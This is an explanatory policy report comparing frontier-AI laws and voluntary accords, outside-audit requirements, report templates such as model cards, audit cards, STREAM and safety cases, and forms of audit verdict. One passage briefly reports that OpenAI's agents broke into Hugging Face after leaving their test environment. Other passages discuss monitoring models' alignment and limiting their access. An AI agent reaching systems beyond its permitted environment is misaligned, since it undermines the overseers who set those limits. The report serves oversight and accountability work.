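| Instrument | Outside review | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Required, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
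| SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours |
| SB 315 | Independent audit every year | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit every year, plus an assessment at least every six months for the largest developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| White House accord | An external auditor, with no schedule for the work | None |

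None of these instruments names a test that every model must take or a score it must reach. They specify which companies are covered and how quickly those companies must report, but not how much risk is acceptable. The EU AI Act places four broad duties on developers of the most powerful models (evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity), and lawmakers left the details to the code. The code's safety and security chapter turns these duties into measures that a company can sign up to. For example, it allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

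Requirements for outside review have tended to disappear as bills advance. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In Europe, companies objected that the code's requirement went beyond the EU AI Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting of that part of the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Among the enacted state laws in the tables, only Illinois's requires outside review.

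The fines also differ, and a large company may be influenced less by a precise duty with a small fine than by a vague duty with a large one. As enacted, SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation but count each day separately. The EU AI Act limits fines for these developers to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company with $20 billion in revenue broke a reporting duty for 100 days, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California, $100 million under the federal bill and $600 million in the EU.

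### When a precise threshold misses its target

The number of training operations is an attractive way to decide which models a law covers because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, but it is only a proxy for danger. Citing estimates from Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered about six times as many models as California's threshold of 10²⁶. On those figures, California's SB 53 applied only to xAI and OpenAI. It would not have required Anthropic or Google to publish a framework, although both do. The estimates are rough because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use.

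Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵. Lawmakers can deal with this by letting someone adjust the threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model directly. California's legislators dropped a plan to let the attorney general make rules, according to *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the law by FPF, a privacy think tank. Instead, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

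The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. This makes sense if models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. Letting the official lower it too, or designate individual models as the EU can, would fix this.

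A precise rule can also exclude harms it is meant to cover. The bill's definition of harm requires the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to come from a single incident. If a model helped 20 attackers kill ten people each in separate attacks, the 200 deaths would not meet the definition.

By contrast, its definition of a "critical safety incident" is too vague. Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, but the bill's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a regulator could have called it a loss of control because the agents left their test environment. OpenAI could have replied that its engineers could shut the agents down at any time. Listing a few examples, such as "a model reaches an outside computer without permission", would settle the most likely disputes, and the general phrase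 would still cover other cases.

### Two audits in one bill

The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of audit. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check whether it complied. The auditor would report:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework
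- any important departures, with the reasons for them
- how good the developer's internal controls are, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power
- how the auditor worked, what information it saw and what conflicts of interest its staff had

The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The requirement to list departures matters because "substantially" is a loose standard. A developer that kept 49 of the 50 commitments in its framework could be said to have substantially complied, even if the one it broke was the promise to test for biological risks before release. The bill also addresses developers' incentive to promise little. It has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year.

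The timetable is flawed, though, because a developer would have to publish its framework and hire the auditor by the same date, a year after enactment. A developer that did both on the last day would have no record of compliance for its first auditor to examine, unless it had already been following a similar policy.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would face a further check by a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would decide whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials never see. It would also have to describe any limits on its access.

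An IVO would judge a model adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose the expected benefits are worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Experts and simulated experts could differ by a factor of ten when estimating harm from cyberattacks, which suggests that two competent IVOs could easily differ by a factor of three. The test also lets large benefits for a company's customers justify a large risk to everyone else.

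The bill limits this discretion through licensing. Each applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, measurements and methods it intends to use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. This is a sensible compromise because Congress states the aim, specialists propose the detailed rules, and an official can reject them without waiting for a new law. However, IVOs could propose different methods, and a developer could hire whichever IVO had methods that suited it.

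An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a reason to search thoroughly, but also to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect the IVO but make the few serious problems hard to find. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and say which ones should delay a release.

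Six House members, three from each party, sponsored the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of that clause. A single national standard would be easier to comply with and would make audits more comparable, but any mistake in it would apply in every state.

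### How detailed a framework must be

California's SB 53 gives an early indication of how open standards work in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, described it as the first state law specifically about potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Carnegie researchers, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The rationale is that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but people may come to harm if they wait for evidence, so SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence.

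Ziosi and co-authors leave some choices to the officials implementing the law, including how detailed frameworks should be. The level of detail largely determines whether anyone can verify that developers follow them. One developer might write, "We regularly assess biological risk." Another might write, "Before each release, novices will attempt these five laboratory tasks with the model's help, and we will delay the release if their success rate rises by more than ten percentage points." Both commitments cover biological risk, but only the second is specific enough that an official could show the developer had broken it.

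SB 53 makes this worse by penalising developers that don't follow their own frameworks. The penalty is necessary because companies could otherwise ignore their frameworks, but it makes each specific promise a legal risk, so a lawyer would advise the developer to write something vaguer. California could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every framework to state what the developer tests, when, and what result would change its plans. It would not have to dictate the tests or the acceptable results.

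Verification is the less developed half of the approach. Ziosi and co-authors conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for assessing AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without compulsory audits, officials must rely heavily on what companies publish and report, and on employees who speak up. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act. The field is small enough that one of the report's authors has moved to Anthropic and another to California's emergency services office.

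Researchers have assessed developers' frameworks and practices, with very different results. A 2025 University of Oxford study, cited by CSIS, found a great deal of agreement between several companies' frameworks and the EU code. The AI Safety Index for 2025 found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. In its tracker of the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

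These findings are compatible because a framework can mention every subject in the code and still deal with each one badly. Suppose a framework has one sentence on each of ten required subjects. A reader who only checks whether each subject appears will give it 100%. A reader who scores each subject from 0 for nothing to 4 for a measurable commitment might give it ten 1s, or 25%. Finer criteria distinguish subjects on which a framework makes a commitment from those it only mentions. They would also reveal the lack of numerical thresholds that the Future of Life Institute criticised in 2026.

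Detailed scores have limits too. Scores based on public documents partly measure openness, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private will score badly. A developer could also raise its score by adding the right sentences to its framework without changing anything else. Scoring a framework is a good first step before an audit because it shows which commitments an auditor could check, but it can't replace checking whether the company keeps them.

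### The White House accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to stop them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
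2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the way large companies organise their financial controls, and it puts unfavourable findings in front of people with the power to act. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own controls, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to judge whether those controls are sufficient, only whether they work. If a company decides to monitor 1% of its agents' activity, and the monitor does examine 1%, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even if 1% is too little.

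The accord leaves room for stronger rules later, with a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). For now there is no penalty for breaking it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball also reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

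The companies supplied dates in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has committed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

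The order of these dates is awkward because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will apply. An auditor hired early could point out gaps in the standards while the company is still writing them. But an auditor who helps write them will later judge its own advice, and one who signs a contract in December may agree to a scope before knowing what there is to examine. The December deadline is precise, but a company can meet it simply by signing a contract, however little work the contract requires.

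Desai (2026) raised a related objection in November in *Schellman CEO*, arguing that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work, with accreditation where appropriate.

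Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. The criticism is still sound, and people with other interests have made similar points. Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked for evaluators that frontier companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. It also asked that payment not depend on the findings and that evaluators be open about their methods and access. Some evaluators would benefit from these terms too, but unlike Schellman, they want several specialist organisations inside each company.

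Basic terms like these would fit on a third page. The FRONTIER Act's rules for the yearly audit cover many of them in a few sentences. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. The six companies could adopt these conditions voluntarily before signing their contracts.

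### Who should write the criteria

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know the technology best, but a company that writes its own standards will prefer ones it can meet. Auditors have a similar problem if they choose their own methods while competing for clients, because the most lenient method is the easiest to sell. Legislators have neither conflict of interest, but they revise laws slowly and seldom have the necessary expertise.

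Three states have begun to build something in between. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, all three passed laws on the subject in 2026. Besides Illinois's yearly audits, they include:

- **California's SB 813**, which asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations
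- **California's AB 1405**, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit
- **Virginia's HB 797**, which directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, possibly in time for a bill in early 2027

Illinois requires an audit, while California and Virginia are working out who may conduct one and how. These measures depend on each other, because companies have a reason to hire the cheapest auditor if a compulsory audit has no standards, and few people may use the standards if audits are voluntary. A register helps regulators find auditors and remove dishonest ones, but registration doesn't show how good an auditor's work is.

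An audit standards board would be a more permanent solution. The United States created one for the auditors of public companies in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. That board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. A similar board for AI could publish numbered versions of its criteria, revise them every few months and require each audit report to name the version used. Readers could then compare audits from the same period, and the board could replace outdated criteria without waiting for a legislature to act. The board could also collect cases where a system passed an audit and later caused harm, and use them to improve the next version.

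The main objection to a board is that AI safety may not be ready for one, for the same reasons Cotra doubts it can copy financial auditing. If a board fixed a method now, auditors might stop looking for better ones. The board's experts would also come mostly from AI companies and their auditors, so it could end up protecting both.

A board could reduce the first danger by setting standards for how auditors work before deciding how much risk is acceptable. Accountants and security assessors already know a good deal about sampling records, documenting evidence and managing conflicts of interest. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, an AI certification body, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The board could standardise this kind of work and, on unsettled questions, require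 auditors only to explain their reasoning in enough detail for others to challenge it.

The board could also test its criteria before imposing them. It could give ten auditors the same evidence about one system and have them work separately. If five pass the system and five fail it, the criteria are too open to interpretation. The board could then give them another system with a serious planted fault. If all ten pass that system because the fault lies outside the checklist, the criteria are too narrow.

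## Do standard report templates make audits more informative?

Auditors who apply the same criteria to the same evidence can still write reports that are hard to compare. One auditor may explain what access it had to a model but not who paid for the work, and another may do the reverse. A template gives every report the same fields, usually in the same order, and readers notice an empty box more easily than a missing paragraph. Readers can also combine reports, as Gerchick and colleagues were able to do with New York's bias audits because the city had prescribed the table. Templates also make information faster to find. If finding the auditor's fee takes ten minutes in a free-form report and 20 seconds in a fixed field, checking 50 reports takes over eight hours without a template and 17 minutes with one.

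A report template cannot ensure that its entries are true. At most, it can require them to be specific enough for somebody to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, notes that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A form with a box for emissions would have contained the false figure.

### From model cards to safety cases

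Five designs are in use or under discussion, and they differ mainly in what they describe.

| Design | What it describes | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One AI model | Training, test results, intended uses, limitations |
| System card | A model with its tools and safeguards | Risks, safeguards, reasons for release |
| Audit card | The audit itself | Auditor, scope, method, access, integrity, review |
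| STREAM | One chemical or biological benchmark test | Threat, scoring, elicitation, results, human comparison, interpretation |
| Safety case | The case for calling a system safe in a given use | Claim, argument, evidence, conditions |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic parts. A system card covers more of the product than a model card, though developers use both names for the documents they publish with new models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, points out that a system card is usually the developer's own account. Readers can learn from it why the developer released the system, but not whether that decision was right.

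These cards have become much longer. Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the 122-page card for Claude 4 had 36 pages on frontier risks and 29 on alignment, but only about two on external evaluations. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns such documents into trading cards, lists the GPT-6 Astra document at 28,000 words, or nearly two hours' reading.

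Longer model cards have not made models easy to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, complain that companies often test different things, and that they may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark. Two cards can both have an "Evaluation" section and share no comparable number, so a common heading helps only if the template also specifies what goes under it.

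Audit cards describe the examination instead of the system. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up their template from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six kinds of information:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background
- **What:** the version and parts examined, the purpose, and the changes that would make the findings obsolete
- **How:** the method, and how to interpret the scores
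- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and how much time, money and computing they had
- **Integrity:** how the company chose and paid them, their conflicts of interest, and any limits in the contract
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can report an error

Auditors should also state their assumptions and limitations throughout, and justify their choices. They can add all this to an existing report instead of publishing a separate card.

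STREAM is much finer-grained, with 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a stricter one worth a full point. For example, a developer that used only part of a benchmark meets the minimum by reporting how many questions it asked. For full credit, it must also report the length of the original test and explain how it chose the subset.

The information must also appear in the report itself, because a reader who has to collect the evidence from a dozen documents will probably miss some of it. If the benchmark's paper includes human scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them.

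### How a safety case exposes a missing step

A safety case, according to the University of Göttingen's *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. An invented case for a bank's refund agent might look like this:

- **Claim:** The agent will not lose the bank more than $10,000 a month in improper refunds.
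- **Argument:** It cannot pay more than $100 at a time, or make more than 100 payments a month, without a clerk's approval. Even if every unapproved refund were improper, the loss would be $10,000.
- **Evidence:** The payment system's settings, and 500 failed attempts to get round the two limits.
- **Conditions:** The bank does not raise either limit.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument covers only the refunds that no clerk sees. If clerks approve improper refunds too, the loss could be much larger, and the bank has no evidence about how often they do. A model card could contain the same facts under "safeguards" and "evaluation" without revealing this gap, because it has no field that connects the evidence to a conclusion.

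The format is risky because its writer starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. A reviewer should therefore try to write the case that the system is unsafe, and the developer should publish the objections it could not answer.

### Which fields stay empty

Developers often don't complete voluntary templates. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, although those models received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used software to detect which sections each card contained.

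| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, which they already knew, and left out how well it worked and where it failed, which takes effort to find out and may be unflattering. Some model-building tools calculate emissions and add them to the card automatically, and these tools produced about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. Designers of other templates could also have software fill in facts that a computer already records, such as the model version, the test date and the number of runs.

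A completed section may still contain very little information. Disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 11.6% of limitations sections across all model cards. Such a warning may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it which inputs cause the model to fail.

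These figures describe Hugging Face in 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later rated 100 of the site's cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics, computing requirements and model architecture, but only about 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). The newer figure for evaluation can't be compared directly with the earlier 15%, because the newer study rated a small sample by category, while the older one searched every card for particular sections. Both studies found that cards covered technical details much more often than information relevant to safety.

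Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared the models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately, which suggests that users care whether a card exists. The rise doesn't suggest that users chose better models because of the cards, since a good card should sometimes reduce downloads by helping people see that a model is unsuitable.

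### Missing information about the audit itself

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. For each component, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Component | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
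| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |
| **All nine components** | **0.86** |

No report scored 2 for access or integrity. Only three received any credit for integrity, and these tended to describe contracts with participants in comparison tests rather than with the evaluators. The seven reports by outside evaluators averaged about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' own, but all seven scored zero for integrity. Readers could not tell from these seven reports how the company had chosen the evaluator or on what terms. None of the 20 reports specified what would make its findings obsolete.

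The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. Evaluators get full marks for review if they state and justify that nobody reviewed their work, while excellent work gets zero for access if the evaluators forgot to describe their access. A three-point scale also hides large differences between reports with the same score. METR's 2026 reports, which disclosed the limits on its access and the companies' right to redact, would probably score higher than its earlier ones.

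One explanation for the gaps is that few rules ask for the information. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only two required or recommended reporting on auditors' access and resources, and eight on integrity. This can't fully explain the gaps, because reports covered integrity less than access even though more of the rules asked for it. Writers may also be reluctant to discuss fees and contracts. A compulsory field would help in both cases, because it would remind writers who forgot and make deliberate omissions visible.

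### What STREAM found in three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, chosen from companies that already disclosed more than most. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. On their best-reported tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 scored 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5 of 19.

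Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the chart, the new model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the rest. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, so the comparison favours the model.

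Changes to a test's format can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a recommended version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI could not have flagged that its format differed from one not yet published, but the case shows why STREAM has a field for the answer format.

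Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve considerably just by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or a full account of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and none specified which results would have changed the conclusion. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions, but a developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how hard a question is.

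Two people scored most of the tests independently and settled their disagreements in a meeting with a third, so the figures depend partly on judgement. All three reports predate STREAM, so they provide a baseline for later reports but can't show whether the standard changes what developers write.

### When somebody collects the answers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to showing an effect. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory answer. In 2023 the researchers searched for the answers themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but required each company to submit a report, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to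 information that companies had not published before, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The set of companies changed somewhat between the two years, which could affect the averages but doesn't explain the new disclosures. Precise questions, combined with pressing companies for answers, brought out facts that years of free-form publication had not.

In 2025 the average fell to 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The scores for the two years are not directly comparable, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and made others stricter, and only nine companies appeared in both years. But companies also cooperated less. The share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not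 in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions if it wants to. Other companies evidently had little reason to. Low scores may even discourage disclosure if critics attack the gaps in a published report more than they attack companies that publish nothing. A regulator could remove the advantage of publishing nothing by making the core fields compulsory.

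Even one well-completed model card can help users who previously had none. In November 2026 OpenAI released software for detecting images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that gave evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that online platforms had relied on a few opaque tools, and that this card supplied critical information for using such a system effectively. Margaret Mitchell, who introduced model cards, co-wrote the article and has an obvious interest in their success, but platforms need error rates to plan their work regardless. If a platform checks ten million harmless images a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means staff must review 10,000 wrongly flagged images, while a rate of 0.01% means they must review 1,000.

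### The Carnegie Mellon framework

A template filled in from documents will contain only what somebody wrote down. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore put interviews before the report. Their framework has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix shows how far each group of people is involved at each stage. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system, and the stages run from deciding whether AI is worthwhile to monitoring it in use.
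2. An interview protocol lists questions for each group.
3. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each topic.
4. A report template presents the findings, an overall grade and recommendations based on the next level up.

The maturity matrix rates process and outcome separately. For example, one criterion is whether a system fits the organisation's work. A team is "lagging" on process if it never considered how people do the task today, and "lagging" on outcome if the old way is better in every relevant respect. A single rating would hide cases where a team plans carefully but still builds something worse than what it replaces.

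Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. A large private firm had already retired the first, a tool for tagging business documents, and a public agency was still testing the second, a tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. A leader at the firm said the project had come from the business's eagerness to show it was "doing something in the AI domain", and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The "intended use" section of a model card would probably not include either remark. At the housing agency, a user had wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it.

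They then gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views. Most found it comprehensive and thought experienced professionals could use it, though one considered it too high-level and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. One expert could not imagine any company they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

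Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is early evidence. The people who designed the framework also ran the trials, and they used the first one to help write the maturity matrix. They interviewed no one in need of housing. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials did not properly test the half of the matrix that rates outcomes. The experts judged a presentation without using the framework themselves. PwC, an accountancy firm that could sell such assurance, was among the sponsors. A stronger test would compare how many planted faults auditors find with and without the framework.

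The interviews still look worth copying. Their main drawback is the time they take. Each lasted one or two hours, so the seven at the housing agency took between seven and 14 hours, not counting analysis.

### Boilerplate and box-ticking

The main objection to templates is that they show companies what to write to look thorough. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a forum post by someone with an auditor's perspective, criticizes existing cards for selective disclosure, flattering metrics and generic limitations. Language models make the problem worse, since they can fill every field with plausible prose in seconds. A report with every field filled may then be less useful than one with blanks, because readers can no longer see what work wasn't done.

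McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent vague answers by replacing vague prompts with narrow questions. A developer can answer "How did you develop the test?" with generalities, but that is harder to do with "Did anyone review the answer key independently?" They also had five people score two real reports using a draft of the standard, and reworded criteria in response.

Requiring a reason for each choice also helps. An auditor who must explain why 200 test cases were enough has to think about the number, and readers can dispute the explanation. Limitations need free text, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in an audit, but the writer should attach each limitation to the result it weakens. A general caveat such as "Testing cannot cover every scenario" applies equally to every result, so it doesn't help readers judge which results are less reliable.

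Some fields will have no answer, so a template should let the writer enter "not done, because" followed by a reason. Otherwise a blank could mean that the auditor forgot, skipped the work or found something embarrassing. STREAM lets a developer without a human performance comparison explain why one was inappropriate or impractical and offer another comparison. Instead of publishing dangerous details, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. "Not done, because of time constraints" could become boilerplate too, so the writer should also state which conclusion the report can't support without the missing work.

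The following two entries, both invented, are for the access field in an audit of the bank's refund agent.

> **Weak:** The auditor received appropriate access to the system and relevant documentation, subject to customary confidentiality restrictions.

> **Strong:** From 2 to 20 March we sent 4,000 messages to version 3.2 of the agent, using the bank's settings. We could read its logs but not its instructions, which the vendor withheld as confidential, so we cannot tell whether the instructions or the model caused the 31 improper refunds. We did not test requests by telephone, because the bank had no test line, and we draw no conclusion about them.

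Someone who only checks for empty fields would pass both entries. But the weak entry could appear unchanged in an audit of a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, which is a sign of boilerplate. The strong entry took perhaps ten minutes longer to write, and it gives the bank a reason to set up a test line and ask the vendor for the instructions.

Staufer and colleagues also worry that the work of filling in more fields would burden small auditors. Their interviewees said that policymakers have little time and tend to read such reports only at a high level. A short compulsory core would suit both groups. In it, the auditor would state what they examined, what access they had, who paid, what they left out and what would make the findings obsolete. Specialists could put the rest in an annex, using a standard like STREAM for each type of test.

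The strong entry could still be false, since an auditor who sent 400 messages might report 4,000. But anyone with permission to read the agent's logs could catch that lie in a few minutes. They could not use any log to settle whether access was "appropriate".

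## What form should the verdict take, and who should see the evidence?

After filling in every field of a template, an auditor still has to reach a verdict. In tests, the bank's refund agent made 31 improper refunds from 4,000 messages, or 0.8%. Suppose the bank had set a limit of 1% beforehand. The auditor could then express the result in four ways.

| Form | Verdict on the refund agent | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
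|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass | Deciding quickly whether to use the agent | How close the agent came to failing |
| Graded opinion | Pass, with comments | Flagging that something needs attention | How serious the comments are |
| Numerical score | 99.2% of messages handled properly | Comparing versions or rival products | Which errors occurred and what they cost |
| Reasoned narrative | Few improper refunds in writing, cause unknown, telephone not tested | Checking and disputing the reasoning | A quick comparison with other audits |

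### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also word their verdicts according to how much work they have done. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for anything odd, then states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the agent breaks the bank's refund policy." For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state the conclusion positively: "The agent complied with the policy in all material respects."

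The two sentences sound alike but can rest on very different evidence. Suppose 3% of the agent's refunds are improper. An auditor who checks 25 refunds has a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who checks 300 has about a one in 9,000 chance. An auditor who checked none could also truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. A limited conclusion therefore means little without a list of what the auditor did.

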